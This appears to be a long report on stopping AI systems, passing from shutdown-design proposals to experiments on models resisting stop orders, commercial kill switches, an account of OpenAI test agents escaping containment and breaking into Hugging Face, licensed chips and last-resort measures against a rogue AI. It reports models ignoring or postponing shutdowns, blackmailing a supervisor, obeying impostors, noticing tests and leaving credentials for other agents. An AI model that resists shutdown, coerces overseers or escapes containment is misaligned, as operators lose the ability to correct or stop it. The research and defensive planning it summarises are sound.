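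Strict rankings can have absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider "shut down when told" more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can plan for its consequences. They compare it with switching off an airplane's autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is ready to take over. Without such a fallback, always obeying the command could cause harm.

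### Making shutdown the agent's first goal

Conitzer gives the agent the primary goal of being shut down, an idea others had explored before him. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that such an agent will shut down immediately if it can, in which case it would do no work.

His solution is to make shutdown too hard for an agent of ordinary ability to trigger. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and a simple shutdown button is between them. Any ability that would worry people should also let the agent out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the web would then visit the site. Until the agent can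 escape the inner sandbox, it pursues its second goal of helping people.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that people following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Every dangerous combination of abilities includes enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system that is strong enough to escape, but not yet dangerous, before they build anything stronger.
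- That system really does escape and press the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions strong, and each could fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model may be far more capable than the last. The agent may delay its shutdown to finish its other work, or create other AI systems to ensure it stays off. The fourth assumption may be the weakest, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

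The design also breaks Thornley's rule that the agent must not cause the button to be pressed. If the agent cannot reach the button itself, it may gain by alarming people until they press it. Thorstad leaves this rule out of his definition because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe does the right thing by encouraging its shutdown. That reasoning is sensible, but it does not cover an agent that creates the danger in order to be stopped.

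The most serious risk for an essential service is that the agent manages to shut itself down only after people have come to depend on it. In Conitzer's example, they depend on it because it had never managed to do so before. Going back to an older model may not help if that model can now escape too, for instance because someone has published the solution to a puzzle guarding the inner sandbox. He therefore suggests using puzzles that an AI will either solve right away or never solve.

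## Testing whether current models accept a stop

Operators need to know whether a finished model will stop when told to, however it was designed. Researchers test this by giving the model a task, ordering it to stop partway through, and recording what it does next. The same model may resist almost every time or never, depending on how its instructions are worded.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

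Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Each model worked through a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered further problems.

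According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown served a purpose. When the user's message included an instruction to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of trials after an instruction that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

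Most models also resisted more when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives before the user's first message. The highest rate of resistance in the study, 97 percent, occurred despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The greater resistance to system prompt instructions is awkward for companies, because they would normally put a rule about shutdown there.

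In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* to test whether ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model looked around first and complied later.

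| What the instructions say | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| The same, and comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown coming only after the answers are in | 100% |

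OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 trials each. If the models valued their own survival, the threat of replacement should have made them resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models could not tell which of two conflicting instructions took priority. They do not claim that their wording works in every setting. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

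Schlatter and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that they never attributed the behavior to a survival drive and also think the models mostly interfere to finish the task. The remaining dispute is about how well clear instructions work, since models still resisted shutdown in some of the team's own trials with clarified wording. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own.

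A reader of Google DeepMind's write-up raised the deeper objection that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is reasoning just as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and that an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning only in the cases somebody thought to mention. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment is evidence only of the former. That is correct, but it should not reassure an operator much, because an agent that someone urgently needs to stop will usually have an unfinished task.

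### Threats of replacement and ordinary work

In a better-known experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did this in 96 percent of trials, and models from other developers often did the same.

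The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and some models identified it as contrived. In a further version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The experiment shows that a model can act this way under pressure, but it does not measure how often one would in an ordinary office.

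Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) come closer to such an estimate in *The Shadow Self*. They had AI models write workplace scenarios that contain no harmful request and can always be handled harmlessly, then ran 21 models as agents in them. In scenarios where the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions, it took a harmful action in 15.8 percent of cases, compared with 20.9 percent across all scenarios. Models were most prone to harmful shortcuts that saved effort (26 percent).

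The 15.8 percent figure includes any harmful act that the scenario made tempting, such as deceiving a colleague or disclosing private data, so it does not measure how often models refuse to stop. Blackmail occurred in only 0.3 percent of the scenarios designed to tempt models into it.

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 endorsed the risky action in 3.25 percent of cases when they described the scenarios and asked it to judge, but took the action in 20 percent when it was an agent in such scenarios. Asking a model whether it would accept a shutdown is therefore a poor test of its behavior.

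Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behavior, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They suggest that models may be copying human protectiveness or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation is established, but the finding matters to any company that plans to use one agent to stop another.

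### Stop orders that the agent can verify

An agent that receives a stop order mid-task cannot always tell whether the operator or an attacker sent it, so a refusal may be sensible caution. *ShutdownMod* lets the model tell the two apart by checking a digital signature on the order.

The researchers tested seven models from 2026. They took 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions of real developers working with an agent. They inserted six differently worded stop orders at ten points in each, which made 63,000 tests in total. A model failed if it postponed the stop, refused it or simply continued working. In smaller experiments they removed the signature check, and also hid false stop orders in files that the agent read during its work. The results for Terminal-Bench 2, where models failed most often, were:

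| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

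Fable 5 almost never ignored a stop order it could verify and almost never obeyed a false one, which is close to what an operator should want, although the second column makes it look disobedient. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient, but it also stopped for most of the false orders. Qwen 3.8 often called genuine orders suspicious and rarely used the check that would have verified them. If an operator sent a verifiable stop order to 200 Qwen agents doing similar work, about 23 would not comply.

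In the developers' sessions, about 61 percent of failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain those failures. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Some models took a warning that their budget was nearly exhausted as a reason to hurry, although it told them to stop immediately.

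The wording of the orders also supports the view that models resist in order to finish the task. In all three sets of tasks, models failed least often when the message said that the requesting team had canceled the task and would not use the changes. In the developers' sessions, models failed 0.3 percent of the time with this message, compared with 2.7 percent with a plain request to stop. An operator can apply this now by having the stop order cancel the task as well.

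Part of the measured resistance may be an artifact of the test, which lists postponing and refusing among the available actions. A model could interpret that as permission. In the developers' sessions, about 70 percent of failures were postponements or refusals, and in nearly a fifth of failures the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone". This problem matters less for the two benchmarks, where most models that failed just carried on with the task. A monitor that looks only for explicit refusals would miss models that carry on this way.

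### Stopping for an impostor

A false stop order can do as much damage as an ignored one if a service depends on the agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts, files and access to a chat server.

One researcher changed their display name to the name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the researcher and the agent had already spoken, the agent noticed that the account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. This time the agent accepted the researcher as its owner, obeyed an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access.

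The same agent also gave in to someone who was not impersonating anyone. It had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the server. It then refused to answer other users, but when its real owner told it to stay, it immediately did. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failure to training that rewards models for responding to distress.

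These single cases can't establish how common the behavior is, but they show why an agent should not judge authority by name or tone. Signatures help only if the model uses them, as Qwen's results show. It is safer for the program around the model to check the signature and end the task itself, because a genuine order then works without the model's cooperation. Testing is still needed, since the model might halt when it reads a false order in a file.

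### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments count different things as failures:

| Experiment | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Getting around the shutdown and answering more problems | Up to 97% |
| Google DeepMind | Anything except immediate compliance | 93% with the original instructions, 0% with clear ones |
| Lynch and colleagues | Blackmailing the supervisor | Up to 96% |
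| Chen and colleagues | A harmful act when the agent faces shutdown or restrictions | 15.8% on average |
| *ShutdownMod* | Postponing, refusing or continuing, with a signature check available | 0 to 11.7%, depending on model and task |

The first two experiments put a shutdown in direct conflict with an unfinished task, and *Agentic Misalignment* added an easy way to coerce people. These designs test whether a behavior is possible at all, so they produce high rates of it. *The Shadow Self* places models in more ordinary situations, where most of them behave acceptably most of the time. Newer models may also be better trained to stop, but these results don't show that, because the older and newer models were given different tests.

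### Developers' rules and the newest models

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from pursuing goals such as self-preservation or evading shutdown for their own sake. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not undermine its overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though it may object openly. It should also behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted by cheema).

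These documents state what developers want, and training only partly achieves it. A ban on self-preservation as a goal also does not cover the most common problem in the experiments, which is models that keep going to finish a user's task.

The newest evidence from developers comes from system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In a card from September 2026, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic evasion of oversight. It found undesirable actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and these were aimed at completing the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

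An operator can't tell from either statement how often the model obeys a stop order. Stop orders are very rare in normal use. If one response in 20,000 came after one, a model that ignored every order would still misbehave in only 0.005 percent of its responses. *ShutdownMod* measured obedience directly, but it tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies that make them have both since released newer models.

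The newer models may also be harder to test. cheema reports test awareness of 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, on the same measure that gave 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

### How to test a particular agent

The best material for a test is the agent's own past work. *ShutdownMod* used two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the stop order included, the benchmark tasks averaged 0.95 and 0.98, and the developers' sessions averaged 0.79. Transcripts of genuine use scored 0.81, so the developers' sessions looked about as realistic as genuine use.

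A company testing its invoice-paying agent could take 50 recorded sessions and insert a stop order near the beginning, in the middle and just before the last payment. The timing matters because a model's failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 percent early in a task to 6.1 percent near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent.

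The company should run each test twice, once with the agent's current instructions and once with instructions that give a verified stop order priority over every task and explain how to comply. If the agent stops only with the second set, the company has found an easy improvement, but the result also suggests that the agent's obedience depends on wording. The company should also vary the stakes. Stopping could delay routine payments in half of the tests and lose the company an important supplier in the other half.

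Each test also needs several kinds of order, with the correct response decided in advance:

| Order | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Genuine, and the agent can verify it | Stop, without starting further payments |
| Plausible, but the agent cannot verify it | Pause and ask the operator |
| False, hidden in a supplier's invoice | Continue, and report the attempt |

Pausing is right in the second case because a late invoice does little harm. For an agent that helps run a hospital or a power grid, an unnecessary pause could be dangerous, so the operator may prefer a different response.

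Testing 50 sessions with every combination of three points of interruption, two sets of instructions, two levels of stakes and three kinds of order gives 1,800 tests. The 36 tests from one session resemble each other, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Even if the agent passes all 1,800, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the agent would fail in fewer than about 6 percent of similar sessions.

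The evaluator should also search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and report those results separately. Suspicion can distort a result in either direction. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, models blackmailed less often when they suspected a test, but Gemini sometimes treated the shutdown as part of the puzzle. In Google DeepMind's trials with an advance warning, Gemini's reasoning raised this possibility in 89 percent of the cases where it failed to comply. Telling a model that the situation is real may not help much. When Chen and colleagues did so, GPT-4.1 took a harmful action in 85 of 400 scenarios, compared with 75 when they called the scenarios fictional, a difference that could be due to chance.

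A model can pass all of these tests and still prevent a shutdown by persuading people not to order one. *ShutdownMod* would score such a model as fully compliant. Some tests should therefore let the agent exchange messages with the person who decides whether to stop it, and record whether it misleads or pressures that person.

Finally, the evaluator has to confirm that the agent has stopped. The agent that agreed to leave the chat server said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then responded to the next person who wrote to it. It could not ignore messages because the program passed each new one to it. For the invoice agent, the evaluator has to check that the program has ended and that the bank record shows no further payments, regardless of what the agent reports.

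## Finding everything that has to be switched off

An agent that passes a shutdown test will probably stop when its operator tells it to. In a real emergency, the operator must also find everything else the agent has started, and may not know at first which system is causing the problem. The less the operator knows about where the problem is, the more they have to switch off to be sure of ending it.

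### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its staff could not find a fault in its trading software in time. The software was ordinary, not AI. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an October 2013 order against the firm.

A technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. When trading opened on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

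Staff searched for the cause while the servers kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Disconnecting all eight servers would have stopped the trading without anyone needing to find the fault. It would also have interrupted the firm's legitimate business, but the firm lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute while it searched.

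An SEC rule from 2010 already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. European rules in force since 2018 go further, requiring a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one algorithm instead of all of them. Neither requirement undoes completed trades, and Knight still held several billion dollars in unwanted positions after its servers stopped.

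### The places where a stop can act

An AI agent depends on several layers of technology, and different people control each one. The speeds below assume that whoever acts has prepared and knows where the system runs.

| Where the stop acts | Who can act | How fast | What else it hits | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task or session | The user or operator | Seconds | Very little | Sub-agents, scheduled tasks, orders already sent |
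| Credentials and tools | The operator, or the service that accepts the credential | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that share the credential | The agent itself, and any credential that nobody listed |
| The hosted model | The company that runs it | Seconds to hours | Every other user of that model | Ordinary programs the agent started, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| A data center's power or network | The site's operator | Minutes | Every other customer at the site | Services that move to another site |
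| The chip (proposed) | Whoever issues its licenses | Up to days | All other work on the chip | Chips without the mechanism |
| The wider internet | Network operators and governments in many countries | Unknown | Almost everything online | Copies that run without a connection |

Stopping a single task is quick and does little damage, but it stops only the program running that task. Suppose an invoice-paying agent has given part of its work to two sub-agents, written a script that pays recurring bills every night, and sent 20 payments to the bank. If the operator ends the agent's session, the sub-agents may continue in their own sessions. The nightly script can keep running without the model, and the bank will carry out the 20 payments unless someone cancels them there. Many companies also run software that automatically restarts crashed programs. It may bring the agent back within seconds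 because it cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash.

The operator should therefore revoke the bank credential first. If the agent, the sub-agents and the script all use that credential, none of them can start another payment while the operator looks for what else has to be switched off. The operator can then disable the automatic restart and the nightly schedule, end the sessions, and ask the bank to hold the 20 payments. If the operator ended the session first, the restart software could undo the stop.

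Commercial products now combine some of these steps. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product manages. An agent that has found a password elsewhere can still use it until the service stops accepting it.

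When agents share credentials, operators have to choose between a stop that is too narrow and one that is too broad. If twenty agents use one key, revoking it stops all twenty, and operators may not be able to tell from the logs which agent misused it. Giving each agent its own key solves both problems and takes little effort.

The company that hosts a model can stop every agent that depends on it, wherever those agents run. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1.

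Cutting power to a data center can also disable unrelated customers in the same building, and the AI service might still survive. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that financial companies build their systems to survive the loss of a site. If one data center fails, traffic moves to another region, backup systems start, and queued tasks may still run. A cloud provider can avoid much of the harm to other customers by suspending the account of the customer responsible, if it knows which customer that is.

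Companies need most of this information before anything goes wrong. A-Team Insight recommends a record of where each AI system runs, which data and tools it uses, which identities it acts under and which business processes it can affect. For the invoice agent, this record would list the sub-agents, the nightly script, the restart software and the person at the bank who can hold a payment. The record has to include what the agent created by itself, so the operator needs to update it from logs as well as the original design.

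### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI did not have a complete record of this kind in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were in an internal test of their hacking skills and escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. Between June 27 and July 29, staff at the two companies had several chances to stop the activity, but each time except the last, something kept running or started again.

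| Date | Who acted | What they stopped | What kept running or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Nothing | The test run behind an alert |
| July 5 | OpenAI | A compromised software server and the agents' credentials | Hacking tests, which resumed on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | The intruder's access to its systems | The agents at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI | The hacking test, and programs and accounts that agents had created | Other work with the same models |
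| July 23 | OpenAI | All work with the main model's family, according to reports at the time | At least one version of the model |
| July 25 | OpenAI | All training and inference related to the main model | One version that nobody had found |
| July 29 | OpenAI | That last version | Nothing known |

The break-in took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The company recognized that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack but did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

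A victim can therefore protect itself without identifying the source. Hugging Face only needed to know which of its own machines and credentials the intruder had reached. But its measures could not stop the agents from doing harm elsewhere. On July 19, six days after the break-in ended, agents at OpenAI gained administrator control over part of the company's research systems.

OpenAI had meanwhile read about the attack without realizing that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had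 used them.

The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a software server to exchange messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Stopping it would have ended only that run, and would not necessarily have prevented everything that followed. On July 5 staff found much stronger evidence, including an administrator account that agents had created, but OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had a way to stop the tests, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

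On July 19, agents based on a different model found security keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping only the model behind the original break-in would not have stopped these agents. After stopping an agent, people also have to look for files, accounts and keys it left behind that another agent could use.

The version found on July 29 is a simpler case. It was a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, and it was easy to overlook because it handled little traffic. Six days earlier, OpenAI had received reports that all such work had stopped. A list based on what staff remember using is likely to omit copies like this one, so searching the computers for anything still producing output is more reliable. OpenAI's report also announced tools for halting every test that involves a given type of agent or task.

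Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done. The advanced commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

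### Copied and published weights

Hugging Face could rely on GLM-5.2 because nobody could withhold it. Every download of such a model is a complete copy, which also means nobody could switch the model off everywhere if it proved dangerous.

Stopping a published model therefore means stopping the computers that run it. The largest models need several specialized chips, so many copies run in data centers that rent out computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict such computing and notes that cloud providers already suspend customers' accounts routinely. But a suspended customer can move to a provider in another country, or divide the work among several providers so that none sees all of it. Providers also have no control over computers that customers own, and smaller models can run on a personal computer.

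Stolen weights pose the same problem, made harder because the thief will hide them. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the versions of its research model into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys.

Some researchers would prefer to prevent dangerous models from spreading. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to limiting the publication of high-risk models or to giving only selected users access. They consider it harder to protect weights from theft, and research on models that run only on particular hardware is at an early stage.

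If nobody could publish a capable model, companies like Hugging Face would depend on providers whose safeguards may lock them out during an attack. Providers could partly fix this by approving security staff in advance. The argument for restricting publication is strongest for models that could do great harm by themselves, because a developer cannot take back a model after publishing it.

### Chips that need permission to run

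If weights are out of reach, governments might still control the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organization in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license". Such a chip would stop unless someone kept renewing its license, so nobody would have to send it a shutdown command.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why the design has to work this way. An "off" signal may never reach a chip that someone has stolen, hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet, while a chip that needs regular permission will stop wherever it is. He proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Every circuit controls some part of the chip's work and goes through these steps:

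1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit's allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the circuit halts its part of the chip again.

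The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old license. The circuits need to store only the public half of the authority's key, which can verify a signature but not create one, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret.

Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Having so many circuits also makes the chip harder to unlock. An attacker normally has to find only one weakness, but here would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control.

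Such a chip can keep running until its last license runs out. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection does not disable lawful users, but an authority might then have to wait days for a chip to stop. The wait could be longer if the chip runs slowly, because a license limits the number of operations rather than the hours. A license that lasts two days at full speed would last 20 days at a tenth of the speed. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that chips could require a message every minute. That would stop a dangerous system almost immediately, but a network failure of more than a minute would also stop every chip that depended on the signal.

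The authority's secret key would also become a target. A thief could license chips without limit, and if someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to approve each use.

Parts of this technology are already on the market. The H100 can verify that its built-in software comes from Nvidia, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimates that a change to built-in software could add licensing within a year to existing chips that have a few common security features. This software version would be easier to defeat than thousands of separate circuits, but an attacker might still need expensive equipment and have trouble unlocking thousands of chips.

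Stronger versions are much further off. Ansari classifies off-switches built into the hardware as needing research and development, and cites an estimate by CNAS researchers that chips with such controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. That is five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work. The controls depend on the cooperation of the few companies that now make advanced chips, and new factories in other countries could weaken those companies' position during that time.

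Even a perfect version could not reach the chips already in use that lack the circuits, and it could not distinguish a dangerous agent from a weather simulation on the same chip. Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, enough to train or run AI on a large scale, but a single agent may need only a few. The design therefore suits a slow response to stolen or smuggled hardware better than it suits an emergency.

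### An AI that has spread worldwide

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to developing more powerful AI. They ask what governments would need to enforce a halt, and distinguish between the ability to restrict training a model, adjusting it later, and running it (inference). Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training come too late, and governments have to control who can run it.

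They also rate the technology for tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting what runs there as the most ready, and the technology for controls inside chips and monitoring personal computers as the least ready. Closing the factories that make advanced chips would be technically easy and visible from satellites, but would not affect chips already in use. Governments are thus best equipped to stop AI in large, known data centers, and the authors recommend starting to track hardware now because it will be harder later.

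In an emergency, the authors would first try to find out which machines an AI is running on, for instance from its internet addresses. Identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and freelance-work websites could make it harder for the AI to rent more computers or earn money. The authors think shutting the AI down would be relatively simple if it runs only in data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could stop it, and say even finding it might be "effectively impossible".

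In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines which options might remain in that case. He considers only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of government.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. One explosion might affect more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 square kilometers would receive a strong pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, with strong pulses would therefore take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much damage they would do, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building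 with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better protected. The pulses could wreck the power grid and the equipment people need to fight the AI, yet leave much of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet, either by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow the AI's spread and keep its copies from coordinating. But the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services. A model already running on a disconnected machine would keep running. If chips by then needed regular licenses, lawful users would also lose the use of their computers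 once their current licenses ran out, unless new ones could reach them another way.

The last option is to release other AI programs that hunt the rogue one. These could do less collateral damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. But nobody has shown that they would work against a sophisticated AI, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable. He says governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent an AI from spreading this far. His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, but he told Hall in September 2026 that these could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far. Defenders can use them only if they know where the system is running.

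## Preparing a critical service to lose its AI

Even when defenders know where a dangerous AI system is running, they may hesitate to cut its power if a hospital or bank depends on it. If the hospital or bank can manage without the AI for a while, perhaps at a lower level of service, people can shut the system down without causing a second emergency.

### Why stopping can itself do harm

Chemical engineers have worked on this problem for decades. A refinery or a chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and equipment has to keep running to control it. If someone cuts the power, the cooling pumps stop too, and the reaction may speed up until something bursts. The best-known example is the Fukushima nuclear plant. When an earthquake hit it in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically, as they should have. But their fuel kept producing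 heat, and it melted in three of them after the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off immediately and the machine coasts to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then goes off. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on even after the halt. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, whichever is safer. A large centrifuge, for example, may spin for a long time after losing power, so it can be better to let the motor brake it first.

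Shutting down a whole plant resembles a category 1 stop and can take hours. Staff or automatic controls close valves, release pressure and cool the contents in a set order until the plant reaches a safe state. *The Law of Stop* describes successive layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, sensors trigger an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a limit, and relief valves and physical containment come after that. Engineers commonly design the automatic shutdown so that losing power or signal moves the plant toward its safe state.

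A plant needs several layers of protection because any of them can fail. One night in 2014, several alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff blamed high pressure on a familiar, harmless problem, and toxic gas escaped and killed four workers.

An ordered wind-down needs someone or something to carry it out. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid calls the goal of a wind-down a "minimum risk state". A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to reach one at the side of the road. A ship may need several days to reach port, or it can stay where it is and wait for rescue. McDermid considers an ordered wind-down the hardest kind of shutdown to guarantee, because the system has to keep working safely even if parts of it, including the AI, have failed.

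If the AI itself is the reason for the stop, nobody should rely on it to run its own wind-down. The operator needs to stop the AI immediately and have people or simpler software wind down the service gradually.

### What hospitals, grids, payments and transport would lose

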